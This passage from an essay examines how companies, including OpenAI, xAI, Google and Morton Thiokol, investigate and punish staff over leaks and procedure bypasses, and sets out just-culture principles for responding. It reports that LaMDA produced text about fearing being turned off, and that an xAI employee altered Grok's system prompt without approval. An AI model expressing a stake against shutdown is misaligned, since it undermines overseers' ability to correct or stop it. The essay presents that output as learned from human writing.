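|---|---|---|
| How investigators chose whom to question | They questioned everyone who knew the leaked details | They questioned mainly the company's critics |
| The rule on messaging apps | OpenAI had told staff not to use Signal for this work | Managers used it too, or nobody had mentioned it |
| Treatment of other staff | OpenAI dismissed others for the same conduct | Others did the same and kept their jobs |
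| The information disclosed | A particular secret, sent on a known date without permission | Nothing beyond what OpenAI had cleared |
| Wang's use of the mailbox | She searched for or opened many messages | She opened one message and reported it |
| The person who decided | Someone outside the dispute, who had read the researchers' answers | An executive the three had been arguing with |

OpenAI could check Wang's story fairly easily. Her requests to IT should have left dated records, and the executive knows whether Wang reported the email within minutes. The mail system's log is harder to interpret. A phone app fetches new messages automatically, so the log could show hundreds of connections to the mailbox even if the user had read almost nothing. An investigator who counted each connection as a visit might conclude in good faith that Wang had accessed the mailbox repeatedly.

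Understanding AI points out that the three received different reasons. They had done different things, so this isn't suspicious in itself. It is odder that a leak inquiry led to a dismissal over a mailbox. The investigators may have found a serious breach while checking who had access to what. Or, after failing to trace the leak, they may have looked for any broken rule, which they could eventually find in most people's records. It would help to know whether OpenAI looked just as closely at the mailboxes of the other staff it questioned.

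OpenAI's dismissal of three prominent internal critics on the same afternoon is weak evidence of retaliation. Korbak and Balesni talked to outside researchers all the time as part of their work, so an honest leak inquiry would probably also have reached them early. The evidence would be much stronger if OpenAI had passed over less critical colleagues who had the same contacts.

The published facts don't show whether the three broke the rules, but they justify doubts about the procedure. OpenAI could answer some of those doubts without revealing secrets.

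### Why an employer may withhold its reasons

OpenAI says it keeps individual employment matters private, and has some good reasons to. A detailed accusation could damage a former employee's career and lead to a defamation claim. It might also identify colleagues who gave evidence, or reveal what was in the executive's email. If the leak concerned Astra's design, naming the leaked detail would confirm it to competitors. Even thezvi, who is very critical of the dismissals, accepts there could be legal, ethical and practical obstacles to explaining them.

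OpenAI may also have learned that explaining a firing can backfire. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly which action it fired him for, and thezvi thinks this made the company look worse.

Understanding AI argues that a company that had punished its critics would also refuse to explain a dismissal. The remaining staff can therefore learn very little from the company's silence, and some of them may soon have to decide whether to raise a concern themselves. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues now say they are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Korbak's account is second-hand and comes from someone with a grievance, but people could easily react that way to a dismissal they don't understand.

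Most reasons for staying silent in public don't apply to a private letter to the person dismissed. Balesni already knows what he sent to Greenblatt, so telling him which message broke the rules would reveal nothing new. He has publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three directly. He might publish the letter, but the company could leave out technical details and still give the date, the recipient and the rule.

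For everyone else, OpenAI could ask an outside lawyer or a board committee to read the file and publish a short conclusion on whether the evidence supported the decision and whether others had received the same treatment. The reviewer would have to be free to answer no to either question. Staff would still have to trust the reviewer, but that is better than having to trust the executives who made the decision.

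### Rules for talking to outside evaluators

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI already treated the use of unauthorised "alternative communication channels" as misconduct, but a researcher whose job is to talk to METR can't learn from that phrase alone which channels are authorised.

Greenblatt's two connections to OpenAI show why a list of approved contacts isn't enough either. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a proposal with him, and Korbak was working with him on the attack logs. Neither permission would obviously have covered a conversation about how Astra works, but all three subjects overlap. A discussion of why the agents' reasoning was hard to read, for example, could easily turn into one about the model's design. A usable rule would therefore need to cover at least these points:

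- Who may talk to the evaluator, and on which subjects. Anthropic names the subjects its staff must keep from METR, so an employee there can assume that the others are open.
- Which app to use. A shared workspace that keeps messages would protect the company's secrets and also give an employee proof of what she said.
- Whom to ask about a doubtful case, with an answer the same day. The reply should be in writing, so that nobody has to remember it later.
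- What to do after a slip. Someone who discloses too much by accident and reports it promptly should not lose her job over it.

Rules like these would have left OpenAI and Korbak with much less to argue about. If OpenAI had told him in July to use only the shared workspace, his Signal chats would clearly have been a breach. If it had approved Signal, it could not have cited his use of the app against him. Written permission would also have shown what Balesni was free to discuss. The rules would not have identified The Information's source, and they are not relevant to Wang's mailbox.

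On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Under the terms for Apollo Research, OpenAI selects the staff the assessors may talk to. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story reposted by Head Topics, reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work.

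Assessors also have difficulty using what staff tell them. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The restriction is a sensible protection against gossip, and Apollo's right to report refusals gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

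These terms are clearer than those Korbak seems to have had, but they are poorly suited to warnings. An employee who isn't on the list and thinks her manager is hiding a failed test can't discuss it properly with Apollo without OpenAI finding out. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that an independent investigation would not let the company choose who the assessors speak to. The three dismissed researchers regard the whole programme as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-level access.

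OpenAI could keep the list for routine technical questions but let any employee report a safety concern to an assessor in confidence. The assessor would agree not to publish trade secrets and would look for other evidence before relying on the report. Some staff would probably use this to complain about ordinary decisions they disliked, and assessors would have to spend time sorting those complaints from real warnings.

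## Deciding what happens to the person

Once the investigation is over, somebody has to choose a response, and the choices run from doing nothing to calling the police.

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No action | The rule was unclear, or everybody broke it | Staff may take the rule less seriously |
| Retraining | The person did not know the rule or understand the risk | Useless for someone who knew both |
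| Loss of access | The organisation can't yet trust the person with this channel | The person may have little left to do |
| Formal warning or loss of pay | The person knew the rule and broke it anyway | Colleagues may start to hide their own shortcuts |
| Dismissal | The conduct was reckless, dishonest or repeated | The organisation loses what the person knows |
| Prosecution | Theft, sabotage or another crime | Prosecutors decide, and a trial may expose secrets |

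Loss of access need not be a punishment. If the shop doubts that Joan will follow the approval rule next time, it might take away her permission to edit prompts for three months without changing her pay or title. But it should explain its reason to her colleagues, because the change will look like a punishment to them.

### Just culture

Aviation relies on staff to report their own mistakes, so it has long had to decide how to treat the people who make them. Many organisations used to punish mistakes, and in the 1990s some adopted a "no-blame culture". The psychologist James Reason wrote the foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, a guide by GAIN Working Group E, an international group of airlines, unions and regulators. He calls the no-blame culture a step in the right direction with two serious weaknesses. Organisations that adopted it ignored people who wilfully and repeatedly did dangerous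 things, and they had no way to distinguish blameworthy acts from blameless ones.

A just culture is a compromise in which staff can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment, but know that the organisation will still punish some conduct. Reason says that aviation organisations that have tried this generally judge only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. He gives the figure as a general indication and cites no survey.

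*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), an EU law that covers the reporting of aviation incidents, defines a just culture as one that does not punish front-line staff for decisions "commensurate with their experience and training". Such a culture does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

The usual version of just culture sorts unsafe behaviour into three categories. *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, an article on its use in hospitals, matches each category to a response. Suppose three engineers at the shop each put an untested line into the refund agent's live prompt.

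- Anna meant to edit the test copy and opened the live one by mistake. That is an honest error, and the remedy is to redesign the system, perhaps by making the two screens look different.
- Ben skipped the test because he was busy and had skipped it before without trouble. That is at-risk behaviour. His manager should coach him, and should also find out why the test takes so long.
- Carl knew that the line might pay customers twice and installed it anyway because he wanted to go home. He consciously ignored a serious risk, which is reckless and may justify discipline.

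An engineer who wanted the shop to lose money would be a saboteur, and the shop could call the police.

The category does not depend on the damage. Anna has made an honest error even if her line costs the shop £50,000, and Ben has taken a shortcut even if his works. If an organisation punishes only the shortcuts that end badly, its staff learn that the others are acceptable.

Joan's case is harder to classify. Under the European definition, her unapproved change would be a wilful violation even if she meant to warn customers. Like CISA's categories, just culture has no obvious place for someone who breaks a rule to reveal a danger. The shop would need to ask, among other things, whether she had good reason to believe the danger was real and whether she had tried the official channel first. The answers should affect the penalty even where the law does not protect her.

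### Who decides what was reckless

The scheme depends on someone, often a manager with an interest in the answer, judging another person's state of mind. In *Just culture*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2008) argues that blame depends on how people describe an act, and that proposals for a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour wrongly treat blame as a property of the act itself. He thinks it matters more who gets to draw the line. Joan's manager might describe sabotage, a customer a warning, and a software engineer a missing approval rule, and each description leads to a different remedy.

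There is some evidence that people do disagree this much. Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, showed short animated films of medical incidents to 449 people in Spain, most of them health workers or managers, but also journalists and patients' representatives. Participants classified what they saw as honest error, at-risk behaviour or reckless behaviour. Their answers matched the researchers' classification 48.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. They did better on reckless behaviour, at 67.4%.

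The researchers reached their classification by consensus after trials with 60 professionals, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a participant was wrong. The study also excluded anyone who had sat on a patient safety or just culture committee, and such people might agree more often. However, none of the films showed a death, because the researchers thought a terrible outcome might sway people's judgement, and real disciplinary panels aren't shielded from such outcomes.

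Lawyers have not settled the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour either. A Lund University thesis, *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence' as introduced in regulation (EU)* (2023), concludes that it is unrealistic to expect Europe to agree on a single boundary.

Dekker's objection is a good one, but an organisation still has to decide what to do about Carl. If it refuses to say what conduct is unacceptable, the angriest manager will decide. The organisation can make the decision fairer by giving it to a small panel that includes people who do the same job. The panel hears what the person did before it hears their name or the damage, and each member writes down how they would categorise the conduct before the discussion starts. The panel also keeps a record of its decisions, so that the next person who does the same thing is treated the same way.

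An appeal outside the organisation would also help. The Luxembourg government's *Just Culture Body* describes a dedicated body that takes complaints from aviation staff who think their employer has punished them for a safety report. AI companies have no equivalent, so a dismissed researcher's main options are to sue or to go to a journalist.

### Blake Lemoine and Google

Blake Lemoine was a software engineer who had worked at Google's parent company for seven years. In 2022 he was testing LaMDA, an unreleased Google language model that could hold a conversation, and came to believe it was sentient. CNN (2022) reports that in April he sent Google's top executives a document with excerpts from his conversations with LaMDA. In one, LaMDA produced a passage about a deep fear of being turned off. Language models learn to produce such text from human writing, and most experts did not think this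 passage showed any feeling.

Google put Lemoine on paid leave in June, and he made his claim and the conversations public. In July it dismissed him. The company said it had reviewed his claims extensively and found them "wholly unfounded", but that it dismissed him for persistently breaking its employment and data security policies, including the duty to protect product information. According to TechPowerUp, Lemoine replied that he had only shared a conversation with a coworker.

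That answer doesn't work even if LaMDA was a coworker, because a conversation between two colleagues about an unreleased product would also be confidential. Google's distinction between Lemoine's opinion and his disclosures is plausible, because by its own account it had discussed the opinion with him for months before dismissing him. However, Lemoine said his leave was connected to ethics concerns he was raising inside the company. If so, the official process had begun to look like punishment before he went public.

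### Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its safety team, in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo first reported the dismissal in The Information. They wrote that the company had accused him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking, and that it wasn't clear what either had leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his own account in a podcast that June, summarised in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He had written a document about the safety and security measures that future AI would need, and had shared it with outside researchers (three, according to the Free Press Journal). OpenAI told him that the document contained sensitive information, citing a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) by 2027 or 2028. He replied that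 the company had already published a similar timetable, that he had removed anything sensitive, and that staff shared documents like this all the time.

He also said that he had earlier written in a memo that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. After a security incident he sent the memo to some board members, and the personnel department gave him a formal warning. When OpenAI dismissed him, he said, it told him the memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning".

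If that is accurate, the document was a minor breach at most, and the penalty depended on a report to the board. The board is the highest official reporting channel, so a company that punishes staff for using it is treating the proper procedure as a bypass. But this is one man's account. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment, and may have had evidence about the document that he left out.

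Fortune (2025) reports that two months after his dismissal he published a widely read essay on the future of AI, and that he then built a hedge fund based on its argument. Few people who lose a job over a disclosure do as well, so his success is a poor guide to what others can expect.

### Benjamin De Kraker and xAI

Benjamin De Kraker worked on xAI's Human Data Team. On 8 February 2025 he posted on X his personal ranking of AI models for writing code, with three OpenAI models at the top, followed by "Grok 3 (expected, tbd)", which xAI had not yet released. Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to* (2025) reports his claim that the company told him to delete the post or face dismissal, because acknowledging that Grok 3 existed had revealed confidential information.

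He pointed out that xAI and Elon Musk had both discussed Grok 3 in public. He refused to delete the post and resigned. Musk responded publicly, "That's weird." xAI does not seem to have given its own version of events.

On De Kraker's account, the stated reason was a bad one, because a company can't sensibly treat as secret something its owner has announced. A better reason would have been that outsiders might see an employee's forecast that the new model would come fourth as inside information. De Kraker suspected that the low ranking had annoyed someone. xAI could have asked him to remove the forecast and explained why. Whoever gave the order may not have checked with anyone senior, since the head of the company found the order strange.

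### The unnamed xAI employees

In the same month, an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt without approval to shield Musk and Donald Trump from criticism. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said on X that the person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results saying*). He also said that the system was working as it should, because users could read the prompt and the company reversed the change once they complained.

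Babuschkin mentioned no sanction. If his account is right, a new employee meant well but did not understand the rules, which calls for retraining and for software that blocks unapproved changes. Instead the company publicly blamed the employee. Babuschkin gave no name, but colleagues could probably work out which recent arrival from OpenAI he meant, and the employee could hardly reply without confirming their identity.

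xAI did not say what happened to whoever made the second unauthorised change, in May. As far as the public record goes, xAI threatened to dismiss a man for naming a product everyone knew about, and is not known to have punished anyone for altering what its chatbot told the public.

### Allan McDonald and Roger Boisjoly

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers had recommended waiting for warmer weather because they feared cold would stop the rubber seals in the joints from working. Four of the company's executives overruled them. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign the authorisation.

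McDonald and Roger Boisjoly, a specialist in the seals, described that argument to the official inquiry. They broke no formal procedure. But in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly recalls that company lawyers advised the witnesses to answer only yes or no and volunteer nothing, and that he and McDonald ignored them. Boisjoly also gave a member of the inquiry a packet of his old memos, which upset the company's lawyer.

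On 2 May McDonald and Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident what had happened to them since. McDonald had directed the booster motor project. After he testified in February, managers moved him to scheduling and put his staff under somebody else. He later became "Director of Special Projects", still without his old staff. Boisjoly was now "seal coordinator" but no longer dealt with NASA. The commission's chairman, William Rogers, asked McDonald whether he had in effect been "punished for being right", and McDonald said he felt he had. Rogers thought the company should be promoting such people.

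Thiokol denied punishing anyone. Its aerospace chief, Ed Garrison, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs* that the company had changed a lot of duties but had not "demoted anyone". Its chairman, Charles Locke, told a House committee in June that McDonald had spoken harshly about NASA, and that the company wanted him to work where he would have less contact with the agency, to avoid friction. It had similar concerns about Boisjoly. Locke admitted that the company had not considered how this would look.

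That explanation is believable. NASA was a vital customer, and Arnie Thompson, another engineer who had opposed the launch and testified about it, kept his job. But by Locke's own account, the company moved McDonald because of what he had told the inquiry. An engineer deciding whether to testify next time would care little whether the company called this punishment or customer relations. The company also kept two people who had been right about the joint away from NASA while others redesigned it.

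Thiokol had also moved some of the executives who approved the launch. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Morton Thiokol Demotes Some Who Approved Shuttle Launch*, one of the four became a deputy and two lost their authority over the booster engineers. The fourth, Joe Kilminster, who had signed the authorisation in McDonald's place, kept the same responsibilities.

### Pressure from Congress

Thiokol came under pressure within weeks of the commission publishing the engineers' testimony. The Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished* describes a letter of protest from more than 30 Democratic senators and an investigation by NASA's inspector general. Locke added to the pressure by telling The Wall Street Journal that things would be different once the inquiry was over, because people were paid to work and not to "wander around the country gossiping". He later apologised.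 Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced a House resolution threatening to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts.

The company relented, but accounts differ on how far. KPBS (2021), a public broadcaster, says in an obituary of McDonald that Thiokol promoted him to vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints. He stayed until he retired in 2001. Boisjoly wrote that McDonald only got his old job back, that a press release made this sound like a promotion, and that others were running the redesign. Boisjoly was writing within about three years of the accident, so the promotion may have come later, but the two accounts of the redesign are harder to reconcile.

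Boisjoly did much worse. The company formally restored his contact with NASA, but some colleagues thought his testimony was damaging the company, and he says people generally ignored him. He went on sick leave in July 1986 and qualified the following January for long-term disability pay at 60% of his salary. According to an obituary quoted in Physics Today, he had headaches, double vision and depression. He later won a prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. According to UMass Lowell's *Roger Boisjoly ’60 Warned NASA of Potential Danger to the Space Shuttle*, he also started a forensic engineering business and gave more than 300 lectures.

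Senators could make Thiokol change a job title but had no power over whether Boisjoly's colleagues talked to him. An organisation that wants to keep someone like him also has to address how his colleagues treat him, starting by having managers tell staff that testifying was part of his job.

### What the outcomes followed

The cases can be used to test whether the outcome depended on the harm the person did, their motive, their seniority, or the publicity.

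| Person | Harm from the act | Motive, by their or the company's account | Position | Publicity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine | None shown beyond the disclosure | Ethical concern about LaMDA | Engineer | Worldwide | Dismissed |
| Aschenbrenner | None made public | To discuss safety plans | Researcher | Mostly after dismissal | Dismissed |
| De Kraker | None apparent | To share an opinion | Data team member | A post on X | Resigned under threat of dismissal |
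| xAI employee, February | Skewed answers to users | To help the company | Unknown | Widespread | Blamed in public, sanction unknown |
| xAI employee, May | Political replies to unrelated questions | Unknown | Unknown | Widespread | Unknown |
| McDonald | None | To tell the inquiry the truth | Project director | National | Sidelined, then restored |
| Boisjoly | None | To tell the inquiry the truth | Staff engineer | National | Sidelined, partly restored, left ill |

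The harm employees caused explains very little about who lost their jobs. The two xAI employees changed what a chatbot told the public, which is the most direct harm in the table, and neither is known to have lost a job, while three people who shared words or documents lost theirs. None of those three people's employers showed publicly that the disclosure had damaged it, though companies may reasonably fear the next leak more than the last one.

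Motive isn't a much better guide. Nearly everyone in the table claimed a good motive. xAI treated it as an excuse for the employee in February, but it didn't help Lemoine or De Kraker.

Seniority may have helped McDonald, who had run a project and recovered far more than Boisjoly did, but the two men also differed in health and in how their colleagues treated them.

Publicity rescued McDonald's career, but Lemoine had at least as much and lost his job anyway. One difference is that the Thiokol engineers had powerful allies. A presidential commission had confirmed their story, and members of Congress could threaten the contracts that kept the company in business. Few people with influence over Google thought Lemoine was right. An employee who expects publicity to protect them should therefore ask who would take up their case, and whether the employer needs anything from those people.

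In each of the three departures from AI companies, the employer had already objected to something the person did. Google had argued with Lemoine for months, OpenAI had warned Aschenbrenner, and xAI had told De Kraker to delete his post. OpenAI also cited repeated violations when it dismissed three researchers in 2026. It is usually fair to treat a second breach more severely, as long as the first one really was a breach. If Aschenbrenner is right, his first alleged breach was sending a memo to the board.

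These cases are very few and not typical. A bypass that ends with a quiet conversation almost never reaches a newspaper. Suppose 100 people bypass a procedure, and their employers dismiss 10 and deal privately with the other 90. If four of the dismissals and two of the private cases become public, outsiders will see six cases and conclude that employers dismiss people two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is one in ten. None of the people in the table faced a known accusation of theft or sabotage, so the cases also don't show how institutions treat malice.

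### Deterrence and lost reports

The argument for punishing careless people is that those who know they may be punished for creating a risk by accident have an extra motive to take care. GAIN Working Group E's roadmap quotes this argument from the American Law Institute's 1962 model criminal code. The roadmap contrasts this with the argument, in a 1983 legal article, that a negligent person is by definition unaware of the danger and so may be impossible to deter. The two positions are partly compatible, because a penalty might persuade someone to read every label twice even though it can't stop them from misreading one.

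People stop reporting problems when they expect to be punished for what they report. Denmark provides some of the best evidence, because it changed its law for a whole industry at once. Before 2001, pilots who reported a problem risked prosecution, and the press could obtain their reports. From August 2001 reporting was compulsory, the authorities had to keep reports confidential, and they could not prosecute people on the basis of what they reported. Denmark described the results to a conference of ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Reports about flights rose by more than 75%. In 2002 the aviation authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds. About a quarter came from air traffic control, including many of a type nobody had reported before, and they revealed many cases in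 which an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway.

Denmark introduced mandatory reporting and protection from prosecution together, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the rise in reports came from each. The figures also come from the authority that designed the system, and they cover reports, not accidents. Still, people probably wouldn't have reported their own mistakes so much more often if they had still expected to be prosecuted.

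*Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture*, a study of hospital nurses, notes earlier research in which health workers said they did not report errors both because they feared blame and because they did not believe a report would change anything. An organisation that stops punishing people but never fixes what they report will still receive few reports.

A rough calculation shows how threatening dismissal might leave more mistakes hidden at an AI company. Suppose its engineers accidentally start an agent with weaker safeguards 40 times a year and report 30 of those mistakes, so 10 stay hidden. The company then announces that it will dismiss anyone who does this. Engineers take more care and make a fifth fewer mistakes, 32 a year, but report only 40% of them. About 19 now stay hidden, nearly twice as many as before. At that reporting rate, the company would have to cut mistakes by about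 58% from the original 40 to get back to 10 hidden ones.

The numbers are invented, and a threat would prevent fewer reports in a company that already receives almost none. Deliberate misuse is different because a thief was never going to report himself. Punishing him severely loses no reports from him and may deter others.

Colleagues may not be able to tell which kind of case they are looking at. They may see only that someone who had complained about safety has gone, or that John Barnett waited seven years for a ruling on his complaint against Boeing. An organisation can reduce this confusion by publishing a short, anonymous list each year of the bypasses it dealt with, giving the type of act, the category it chose and the response. In a small company, people will guess some of the names, so the list may have to cover several years. If the list shows 20 honest errors with no penalty and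 one dismissal for copying model weights, the next engineer who starts the wrong agent by mistake has a reason to report it.
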